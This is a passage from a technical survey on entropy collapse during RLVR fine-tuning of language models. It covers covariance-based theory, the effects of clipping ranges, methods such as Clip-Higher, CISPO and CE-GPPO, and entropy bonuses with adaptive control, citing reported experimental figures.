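If the unlikely token is the correct one, the expected reward is 0.1, and the advantages become −0.1 for the likely token and 0.9 for the unlikely one. The covariance is then −0.198, and entropy rises. Under the vanilla gradient, the covariance is +0.036 when the likely token is correct and −0.036 when the unlikely one is, so entropy changes in the same direction in each case, but by less.

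The example also suggests that entropy falls steeply and then levels off because each step can remove less entropy as the policy approaches certainty. If the likely and correct token has a probability of 0.99, the natural-gradient covariance is only 0.045, and at 0.999 it is 0.007.

### Likely and unlikely tokens, rewarded and penalised

In actual training, the optimiser learns only from tokens that the policy sampled. A positive advantage raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the results into four cases. In the two-token example, a single sampled token with an advantage of +1 or −1 changes entropy by these amounts per unit of step size:

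| Sampled token | Advantage | Entropy change | Name used by Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.9) | +1 | −0.040 | Exploitation |
| Unlikely (0.1) | +1 | +0.356 | Exploration |
| Likely (0.9) | −1 | +0.040 | Error correction |
| Unlikely (0.1) | −1 | −0.356 | Suppression |

Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one makes the distribution more concentrated, which lowers its entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises entropy.

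The unlikely token has nine times the effect of the likely one, but the policy samples it one ninth as often. If both tokens always had the same advantage, the effects would cancel exactly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that this cancellation holds for any next-token distribution when sampling is on-policy. To first order, then, reinforcing all sampled tokens equally does not reduce entropy on average, and entropy falls only if the advantages favour the likely tokens.

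Wang and colleagues also derive the threshold that separates likely tokens from unlikely ones. If an update raises only one token's logit, entropy falls when the token's probability is above *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the entropy at that position, and rises when the probability is below it. The threshold depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens. A token with probability 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.51 if a single other token has the remaining 0.6, but well above the threshold of 0.17 if six other tokens have 0.1 each.

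A GRPO step moves all the logits at once, which shifts the dividing line. Wang and colleagues give each token a score

$$S_a=p_a(H+\ln p_a)$$

and show that the entropy change after sampling token *k* is

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\Big(S_k-\sum_a p_aS_a\Big)$$

where α combines the learning rate, the probability ratio and the advantage. Rewarding a token lowers entropy only if its score is above the average score at that position.

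The correction matters most for tokens with intermediate probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.389, so the simpler rule predicts that rewarding the second token lowers entropy. But that token's score of 0.011 is below the average of 0.053, so entropy rises. The update takes probability mainly from the first token, which brings the top two closer together.

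*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar factorisation, in which one factor is the advantage and the other depends only on the token and its position. The second factor is known before the reward, so a trainer can use it to tell which tokens would narrow the distribution if rewarded.

### Why the covariance stays positive

Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO. They treated each response as a single action, computed the covariance across the responses to each prompt, and divided log-probabilities by response length. The covariance was large early on, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower level. It remained positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

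They attribute this to good calibration, meaning that responses the model gives a high probability are more often correct. The finding that wrong responses have higher token entropy than correct ones is consistent with this explanation. Cui and colleagues also divided the prompts into three groups by accuracy. Covariance was highest on the easiest prompts and lowest on the hardest, where a response's high probability is a poor indicator of whether it is correct. Training on easy problems should therefore lower entropy faster.

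### Positive advantages as the cause

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the entropy loss to tokens with positive advantage. An update on such a token raises its probability and lowers that of all the others. They argue that because the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, these updates concentrate probability further, while updates on tokens with negative advantage take probability from likely tokens and spread it over the rest.

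To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either negative or positive advantages left out, using four updates per batch. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats without negative advantages, slightly below the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO, and at 0.884 without positive advantages. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, the corresponding figures were 0.028 and 2.18, against 0.038 for GRPO, although entropy fluctuated strongly in the run without positive advantages. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in their experiments.

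The Qwen model was more accurate when trained on both positive and negative advantages than on either alone. Its average across the five mathematics benchmarks was 45.0% with GRPO, which uses both, compared with 42.3% without negative advantages and 42.7% without positive ones.

The contrast in entropy is too large to be chance, but the sampling argument doesn't fully explain it, because it leaves out the larger effect a rare token has each time the policy samples it. By the first-order formula, both halves of the data should push entropy in the same direction. When the likely token in the example is correct, rewarding it lowers entropy by 0.9 × 0.040 = 0.036 on average, and penalising the unlikely token lowers it by 0.1 × 0.356 = 0.036. The same holds for any number of tokens, because the effects of rewarding every sampled token cancel out.

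The two runs therefore probably differ because of something the formula omits. Three of the four updates on each batch were off-policy, where the cancellation no longer holds. Clipping and the shared weights of a real network could also cause rewards and penalties to have different effects. Positive advantages clearly drive the collapse in these runs, but the reason is less certain.

### Entropy flow

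A single covariance figure doesn't show how strongly tokens push entropy up and how strongly they push it down. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated the entropy change from each sampled token and separated the tokens that raise entropy from those that lower it. They call the balance between the two the entropy flow.

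When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the *DAPO* problems, entropy started at about 0.25 nats and dropped sharply in the first 50 steps. The net flow was strongly negative during those steps, meaning that decreases in entropy outweighed increases. Later the net flow approached zero and entropy stopped falling. By then entropy was close to zero and could fall little further, so the balanced flow does not indicate recovery.

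The analysis treats collapse as an imbalance between two opposing groups of updates, which a trainer could correct by reweighting either group. Xu and colleagues estimate each token's contribution with a first-order formula that makes the same tabular assumption as the theory, so their analysis does not test the theory independently.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) splits the change in entropy differently, by dividing the vocabulary into two groups of tokens. The covariance then separates exactly into a part within each group and a part for probability moving between them. Entropy can therefore fall because the policy has narrowed its choice within one group or because it now favours one group over the other.

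### How well the formula matches measured entropy

Cui and colleagues found that the curves for covariance and loss of entropy had similar shapes over a whole run, but the match is much weaker from one step to the next. Jin and colleagues recorded both quantities in five training settings, using the vanilla and natural forms, and found only small rank correlations. They suspect that AdamW is the reason, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps.

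Hao and colleagues blame a different simplification, which they say treats all positions in a batch as if they had the same entropy. When Cui and colleagues compute a covariance for individual tokens, they compare each token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch. In a batch with an average entropy of 0.3 nats, a token with probability 0.4 looks unlikely, even if it is by far the most likely option at its own position. The objection applies to this shortcut but not to the derivation of the original formula, which takes the covariance separately at each position.

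Hao and colleagues' estimate includes the entropy at each position, the token's probability and advantage, and whether clipping removes the token's gradient. They compared this estimate and the batch-wide covariance with measured entropy changes during GRPO training of three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation with the measured changes was between 0.61 and 0.72 for their estimate and between 0.04 and 0.08 for the covariance. The Pearson correlation for their estimate was only about 0.4, so much of the change remains unexplained.

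The covariance is much more accurate over longer intervals. Yu and colleagues found that it gave the right direction for 95.5% of the entropy changes between successive saved checkpoints. Noise from individual steps probably averages out. The formula therefore explains well why entropy drifts downwards over a run, but it predicts the effect of the next update poorly.

### Which tokens carry the change

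A small number of tokens account for much of the imbalance. Cui and colleagues measured the batch-wide covariance of every token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Tokens, ranked by covariance | Average covariance |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

The top half of tokens contributes 0.5 × 0.152 = 0.076 to the overall average of 0.003, so the bottom half must contribute about −0.073. These contributions nearly cancel, and entropy collapse results from the small positive remainder. The top 0.2% of tokens alone contribute 0.002 × 3.112 = 0.006, about twice that remainder, so without them the average would be negative.

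An experiment by Jin and colleagues supports this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished training with 0.018 nats of entropy under unmodified GRPO. It finished with 0.058 when they removed the gradients of a tiny share of positive-advantage tokens chosen at random, and with 0.209 when they removed the gradients of the same share of high-covariance tokens. So even though batch-wide covariance is imprecise, it identifies tokens that affect entropy far more than average.

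Positive covariance is more concentrated in failed responses. In Yu and colleagues' models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 5% to 18% of the positive covariance in correct responses and 70% to 99% in failed ones. They set the cutoff separately for correct and failed responses, so the figures compare how concentrated the covariance is, not its total amount. For models trained with GTPO, ties at the cutoff brought in more than half of all tokens in failed responses, so the figure for those responses covers far more than the top 1%.

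The effect of an update on entropy also depends on where a token falls in the text. Most tokens in a reasoning text are nearly certain, because they finish a word, copy a number or complete a formula. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of Qwen3 models, finds that the few high-entropy tokens tend to be words such as "however" or "suppose", which mark forks in the reasoning, and that RLVR mainly adjusts the entropy of these tokens. Restricting updates to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave about the same accuracy on Qwen3-8B as updating on all tokens.

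Hao and colleagues likewise measured larger entropy changes at high-entropy positions during the first 50 training steps. In the two-token example, the covariance is zero at an even split, peaks at about 0.22 when the likely token's probability is slightly above 0.8, and shrinks towards zero near certainty. Entropy should therefore fall fastest at forks where the policy already favours one option and that option is usually right. Losing entropy there could also reduce variety the most, because closing a fork removes a whole line of argument and not just a choice of words.

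### Off-policy updates

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most systematic tests of training settings. The tests started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to write long solutions from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The baseline run sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and made one on-policy update per batch, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. After 2,700 steps, the model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025.

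He et al. then made two or four updates per batch, either by splitting the batch into smaller mini-batches or by going through the full batch several times. In all four runs, entropy soon dropped to very low values and test accuracy no longer improved consistently. The on-policy run improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy.

Smaller mini-batches give noisier gradients, which could have caused the collapse in two of these runs. To check, He and colleagues ran on-policy training with 32 or 16 prompts per batch, the same number per update as in the split-batch runs. Entropy did not collapse early, and accuracy eventually overtook that of the off-policy runs. When they raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 256 and kept four updates per batch, entropy collapsed at least as fast.

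Jin and colleagues come to a broader conclusion: extra updates amplify whichever direction entropy is already taking. In their experiments with standard clipping, entropy fell, and it fell further with more updates:

| Updates per batch | Final entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (nats) | Final entropy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

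When they raised the upper clip limit to 0.28 on the Qwen model, entropy rose, and more updates made it rise faster.

The two findings are compatible. Extra updates on one batch repeat roughly the same change in entropy, whether the covariance behind it is positive or negative. He et al. varied the number of updates only in a setting where entropy was already falling, so extra updates could only speed up the collapse.

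Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. Entropy in the Skywork baseline declined only gradually over 2,700 updates, whereas the off-policy runs collapsed after far fewer, so the age of the data must also contribute. Clipping is a plausible factor, since it has no effect on an on-policy update but can block increases in the probability of rare tokens on later updates.

On-policy training does not always prevent collapse. Xu and colleagues compared one update per batch (on-policy) with eight, and entropy fell to nearly zero at about the same speed in both runs. However, they used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for the on-policy run and 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for the other, while He and colleagues used 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> throughout. Jin and colleagues' on-policy run used the same model and problems as Xu and colleagues' run, but with a peak learning rate of 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>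 and sixteen times as many responses per batch, and it retained 0.118 nats of entropy. Taking smaller steps and averaging each over more responses may therefore matter as much as using fresh data.

The effect on accuracy is less consistent than the effect on entropy. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, going from one update to four slightly raised the Qwen model's average mathematics accuracy but lowered Llama's from 26.0% to 21.4%, even though rewards on the training problems increased for both models.

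### Temperature, batch size and group size

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 from 0.325 to 0.117 nats before any training. He et al. report that at a temperature of 0.6, entropy started out extremely low on mathematics problems and fell to near zero within about 100 steps on programming problems. Learning then slowed and eventually stalled.

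They directly compared training temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 using an early version of their 32B model, trained on mathematics with two updates per batch. When both models were tested on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6, the one trained at 1.0 had improved more. Both runs included an adaptive entropy bonus that held entropy near 0.2 nats, so the comparison is evidence that temperature affects learning, but it cannot show how fast entropy would have fallen without the bonus.

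Sampling more responses had little effect on entropy when He and colleagues trained the 7B model with on-policy updates. They tried batches of 16, 32 and 64 prompts and groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses. The entropy curves were similar, and none collapsed. This fits the covariance formula, because a larger sample makes the covariance estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

### Variety in the training data

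Jin and colleagues also tested whether entropy falls faster when the training problems are less varied. They sorted the roughly 17,000 problems into 1,000 clusters of similar prompts, built less varied subsets from the largest clusters, and drew random subsets of the same sizes for comparison. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each subset with one update per batch.

| Training problems | Final entropy, largest clusters (nats) | Final entropy, random subset (nats) |
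|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The full dataset gave 0.118 nats. The clustered subset had lower entropy at four of the five sizes, but the differences are small and come from single runs. The number of problems mattered much more, especially below about 1,200. Variety may not be the only reason, because a model trained on a small set probably also sees each problem more often. Practised problems become easy, and easy problems have the highest covariance.

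Average accuracy was again good despite low entropy. The model trained on the clustered set of 616 problems averaged 45.1% in mathematics, compared with 44.1% for the model trained on the full dataset, but its pass@64 was lower (69.6% compared with 74.4%).

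## How clipping the updates changes entropy

Clipping stops the optimiser from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far on one batch of responses. Clipping also changes entropy, because it restrains rare tokens much more than common ones.

Every probability ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping can only act from the second update on. Strictly on-policy training makes only one update per batch, so changing the clip range has no effect on its entropy.

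### Which tokens the limits affect

The upper limit stops increases for tokens with positive advantage, and the lower limit stops decreases for tokens with negative advantage. With the usual range of 0.2, the probability of a token sampled at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping begins. The upper limit never affects tokens sampled at a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because their probability would have to exceed 1 to reach it.

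The table shows how far a token's logit must move to reach each limit if the other logits stay the same.

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit | Logit increase needed | Lower limit | Logit decrease needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 (unreachable) | – | 0.72 | 1.25 |

Low-probability tokens reach both clipping limits first. *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *CE-GPPO* describes the same pattern at both limits for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

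The upper limit therefore keeps entropy lower than it would otherwise be, because it restricts the increase that comes from rewarding rare tokens. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because penalising rare tokens lowers entropy and the limit restricts that decrease.

The limits apply to each batch separately, so a rare token can still become common over many batches. A token with probability 0.01 that reached the upper limit in every batch would pass 0.1 after 13 batches with a limit of 1.2, and after 10 with a limit of 1.28. In practice it could take much longer, because the policy must first sample the token in a response that earns a positive advantage.

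### Clip-Higher

*DAPO* introduced the best-known remedy for entropy collapse, Clip-Higher, which raises the upper side of the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. *DAPO* keeps the lower side at 0.2 because widening it would let the optimiser push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B from its pretrained version. Under ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and the responses were more varied. They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024 as they added one change after another:

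| Recipe | AIME 2024, avg@32 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the maximum length | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + discarding groups with uniform results | 50 |

Clip-Higher added two points to a run that already ignored cut-off responses. The gain might have been larger or smaller if Clip-Higher had been added first or last. Some of the later improvements may also depend on it, since more varied responses make groups with mixed results more common. Two points on a test of thirty problems is only 0.6 of a problem, so the table is much better evidence for the whole recipe than for Clip-Higher alone.

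### Clipping with random rewards

Random rewards make it possible to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. When advantages have nothing to do with the tokens, their effects on entropy cancel out on average, and any remaining trend must come from clipping. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the size of this trend. For the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at one position is

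$$\Delta H\approx c\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}\,(s_{\text{low}}-H)-p_{\text{high}}\,(s_{\text{high}}-H)\,\big]$$

Here *p*<sub>low</sub> is the probability that a token drawn from the current policy lies beyond the lower limit, and *s*<sub>low</sub> is the average of −ln π over those tokens. The other pair describes the upper limit in the same way, and *c* is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. Since *H* is the average of −ln π over all tokens, each difference is positive when the clipped tokens are rarer than average.

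In the earlier example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, if only the rare token is beyond a limit, the relevant term is 0.1 × (2.303 − 0.325) = 0.198. Clipping at the lower limit then raises entropy by 0.198*c*, and clipping at the upper limit lowers it by the same amount.

The proof that clipped tokens are rare assumes that one token dominates at each position. This is mostly true of language models. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The assumption also matters in practice. In a model with freshly initialised weights, whose distribution is close to uniform, clipping left entropy roughly constant.

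They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards, with three runs per setting. Entropy rose when they tightened the clipping range on the lower side or widened it on the upper side, and fell when they did the opposite. With the range set to 0.2 on both sides, entropy fell in Qwen and in Llama and Olmo models. The coin-flip runs in *Exploration vs Exploitation* had shown the same decline with clipping on.

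When the clipping limits are set equally far from 1, at 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit may have the stronger effect because ratios multiply. A probability that falls to 0.8 times its value must rise by a factor of 1.25 to recover, so a limit of 1.2 stops increases sooner than a limit of 0.8 stops decreases. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 1.28, above 1.25, which could help explain why such a small change can turn falling entropy into rising entropy.

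The theory treats every position separately and assumes plain gradient steps, so Park and colleagues also tested clipping under real training conditions. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update with real rewards, then ran the second update from copies of the model and its AdamW optimiser state, varying only the clipping. Compared with no clipping, the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.00054 nats, the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.00157 nats, and both together lowered it by about 0.00094 nats.

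When the rewards are real, entropy depends on more than clipping. With the upper limit removed and the lower one kept at 0.2, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones, though by less than with both limits. These runs used different model sizes, but the contrast fits the covariance argument, in which correct answers tend to use tokens that are already likely.

Removing the upper limit also improved results with repeated sampling. Across three runs per setting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average pass@32 over four mathematics benchmarks was 58.5% without the upper limit, 53.5% with both limits and 50.2% without the lower limit. Average accuracy was nearly the same without the upper limit (38.2%) as with both limits (38.0%). The standard deviation of pass@32 on MATH500 was 11 points without the upper limit, compared with 1 point with both limits, so at least one run probably did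 much worse than the others.

### Wider, tighter and no clipping

The names of these settings are easy to misread. The lower limit is 1 − ε<sub>low</sub>, so a larger ε<sub>low</sub> lowers the limit and reduces clipping of falling probabilities. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, which also reduces clipping, and it increases entropy. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' title, because "clip-high" there means clipping at the upper limit, which decreases entropy.

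Jin and colleagues compared five ranges on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Before training, the model had 0.366 nats of entropy.

| Setting | Allowed ratios | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
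| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Clip-Free | No limits | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Every change moved entropy in the direction the theory predicts. Entropy still fell by more than four fifths in the run without limits, so clipping cannot be the main cause of collapse, but it does make it worse. In Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, entropy ended at 0.118 nats. With four updates per batch, entropy ended at 0.067 without clipping and 0.018 with the default limits. On these figures, clipping accounts for about half of the additional entropy lost in off-policy training, although each figure comes from a single run.

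Removing the limits did not destabilise training, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the small number of off-policy updates. Clip-Higher had the best pass@64 of the five, but the run with one update per batch scored slightly higher, at 74.4%, with nearly the same average accuracy. In this case, Clip-Higher only restored the variety that on-policy training would have kept.

### When Clip-Higher overshoots

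Clip-Higher has no target for entropy. It loosens the upper limit on increases in token probability by the same amount whether entropy is 0.05 or 0.5 nats, and the lower limit still restricts how far penalties can reduce the probabilities of rare tokens. Entropy rises when these effects outweigh the narrowing of the distribution caused by the rewards.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy climbed well above its initial level, and it did so faster with more updates per batch. *CE-GPPO* reports that entropy under Clip-Higher rose early in training and rebounded from about step 300 when the starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But *DCPO* reports that entropy fell on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under a recipe that included Clip-Higher. Whether an upper clipping range of 0.28 is too large or too small can therefore depend on the model.

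*CE-GPPO* includes a run that shows how the lower clipping limit affects entropy. Tokens beyond the upper limit kept their gradient but tokens beyond the lower limit did not, and entropy rose slightly late in training. Restoring half the gradient for tokens beyond the lower limit at step 585 stopped the rise, and accuracy improved further.

### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

Widening the range only delays when a token stops contributing to the gradient. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare in its 456-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and that their ratios rose so much at the first update that GRPO clipped them in later ones. MiniMax made sixteen updates per batch and found Clip-Higher less effective in that setting.

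Its alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), limits the weight of a token's gradient instead of removing the gradient:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\text{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,A_i\ln\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})\right],\qquad \hat r_{i,t}=\text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

In this formula, π<sub>θ</sub>(*o<sub>i,t</sub>*) is the probability the policy gives to token *t* of response *i*, given the text before it. The stop-gradient operator sg makes the optimiser treat the clipped ratio as a constant. According to Lambert, limiting the weights makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy, and every token still contributes.

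CE-GPPO gives the trainer separate control over the two sides. It multiplies each token's advantage and the gradient of its log-probability by

$$F=\begin{cases}\beta_1(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } r<1-\varepsilon \text{ and } A<0\\ \beta_2(1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } r>1+\varepsilon \text{ and } A>0\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting both β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> to zero gives ordinary clipping. A larger β<sub>1</sub> strengthens the updates on tokens whose probability is falling and lowers entropy faster, while a larger β<sub>2</sub> strengthens the updates on tokens whose probability is rising and slows the decline in entropy. The recommended settings are β<sub>2</sub> = 1 and β<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 or 0.75.

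The following table gives the gradient weights for two tokens outside the range, with an upper limit of 1.2 throughout.

| Method | Rewarded token, ratio 1.5 | Penalised token, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO, lower limit 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CISPO, no lower limit | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| CE-GPPO, β<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, β<sub>2</sub> = 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| No clipping | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The evidence on CISPO is mixed. When MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on *DAPO*'s problems, CISPO matched *DAPO*'s accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. But in the *CE-GPPO* experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, entropy and accuracy both dropped sharply late in CISPO training. CISPO averaged 47.6% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for CE-GPPO and 45.2% for the model before training.

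Different clipping limits may explain the disagreement. The *CE-GPPO* experiments used CISPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, while MiniMax set no lower limit. As the table shows, with a lower limit of 0.8, updates still push a token's probability down strongly after it has halved. This makes rare tokens even less likely and lowers entropy. Without that limit, the push weakens as the probability falls.

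Larger experiments favour CISPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that Khatri and colleagues found it had the best asymptotic performance (the level accuracy approaches as training continues) of the recent algorithms. MiniMax also kept CISPO for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

CE-GPPO's own results come from training two models on about 30,000 mathematics problems for up to 1,000 steps. Scores are avg@32.

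| Method | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2% | 24.1% | 54.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 33.4% | 28.1% | 55.3% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 40.0% | 28.4% | 59.7% | 48.7% |
| CE-GPPO, β<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 | 42.0% | 33.9% | 62.3% | 49.1% |
| CE-GPPO, β<sub>1</sub> = 0.75 | 43.6% | 31.0% | 66.0% | 51.4% |

Clip-Higher made a much larger difference here than in *DAPO*'s sequence, and CE-GPPO improved on Clip-Higher in all four columns. For the smaller model, the better value of β<sub>1</sub> varied between tests, so some of the differences between the last two rows may be noise.

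### Limits that depend on a token's probability

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, keep more gradient by a different route. Tokens beyond the limits still contribute nothing, but the limits depend on the token's current probability *p*:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.5-0.25\,p,\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.3-0.13\,p$$

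A token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.015 under the upper formula and fall to about 0.007 under the lower one. The upper formula mainly lets rare tokens rise further than Clip-Higher does. Chen and colleagues also intended it to restrain likely tokens, but its value never falls below 0.25, so it restrains them less than the default of 0.2 does.

A trainer can use the upper formula to raise entropy and the lower one to reduce it. Chen and colleagues tested three schedules. The first starts with the wider upper limit, returns it to 0.2 by the middle of training and then widens the lower limit, so entropy rises and later falls. The second lets entropy fall, raises it before it collapses and then lowers it again. The third switches to the upper formula when entropy reaches a fifth of its initial value, and to the lower formula when entropy exceeds a ceiling that declines during training.

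After 400 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first schedule scored 33.1% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Clip-Higher scored 30.5% and 12.7%, and GRPO scored 24.4% and 10.2%. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the first schedule scored only slightly higher than Clip-Higher on AIME 2024 (17.0% against 16.5%) and lower on AIME 2025 (9.3% against 11.6%).

Chen and colleagues also ran the schedules with the fixed ranges of Clip-Higher and Clip-Lower instead of the two formulas. Entropy did not follow the intended rises and falls, and it still collapsed.

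## Entropy bonuses, entropy targets and selective token updates

Clipping changes entropy only as a side effect. A trainer can also control entropy directly by adding an entropy bonus to the objective:

$$J'(\theta)=J(\theta)+\alpha H(\theta)$$

An entropy bonus adds α*H* to the training objective, where *H* is the average token entropy and α is the bonus coefficient. Maximising this objective gives a less concentrated policy with slightly lower expected reward. Entropy bonuses are common in other areas of reinforcement learning, such as simulated robotics, but are hard to tune for language models.

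### Why a fixed bonus is hard to tune

He and colleagues tried five coefficients on a 7B model that had already completed the first stage of their mathematics training. With the smallest, entropy still fell towards zero. With each of the others, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. Experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, put the limits elsewhere:

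| Starting model | Coefficient | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B after one stage (He and colleagues) | 0.0001 | Fell towards zero |
| Same | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Exploded, sooner with larger coefficients |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Jin and colleagues) | 0.001 | Fell less than without a bonus |
| Same | 0.002 | Rose continuously late in training |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.001 | Did not explode |
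| Same | 0.005 | Exploded by step 40 |

A coefficient of 0.001 was safe in two of these settings but ruined training in the third. Its effect also depends on the training problems. He et al. ran the same configuration with this coefficient on two sets of mathematics problems, and entropy fell steadily on one and rose steadily on the other.

Such small coefficients probably matter because the bonus pushes entropy up at every position, while the reward's effects on entropy nearly cancel out across tokens. The balance between bonus and reward also shifts during training. Groups with uniform results add nothing to the reward part of the gradient, but they would still contribute to the bonus. He and colleagues discard these groups partly for this reason.

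The extra entropy is often useless because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose two tokens make sense at some position, with probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and the vocabulary contains 100,000 others. Splitting the probability evenly between the two sensible tokens would raise entropy by 0.37 nats, while spreading a tenth of the probability evenly over the others would raise it by 1.44 nats. The bonus therefore rewards nonsense more than a real choice. With even a 1% chance of a nonsense token at each position, fewer than one response in 20,000 would get through 1,000 tokens without one.

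Jiang and colleagues compared a model whose entropy had exploded with the original model on an AIME problem. For the first token, the original put nearly all its probability on a few meaningful options, while the exploded model's distribution was almost uniform over the vocabulary. The exploded model's entropy was also high at almost every later position, but the original's was high at only a few. The researchers suggest that errors compound because a strange token early in a response makes the model less certain about what should follow.

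### Adaptive control

He and colleagues avoid choosing a coefficient in advance by adjusting it during training. Their rule needs a target entropy, which they set to 0.2 nats, and a step size, which they set to 0.005. It keeps a running value *c* that starts at zero. At each training step:

1. Measure the policy's entropy on the current rollouts.
2. If entropy is at or below the target, use *c* as the bonus coefficient. Otherwise, use no bonus.
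3. For the next step, raise *c* by 0.005 if entropy was below the target and lower it by 0.005 if it was above.

The coefficient is meant to be non-negative, so *c* also needs a floor at zero. Without one, a run whose entropy stayed above the target for the first 50 steps would reach *c* = −0.25 and then penalise entropy as soon as it fell below the target.

The following table applies the rule to an invented sequence of entropy values.

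| Step | Entropy (nats) | *c* | Bonus coefficient used | Next *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
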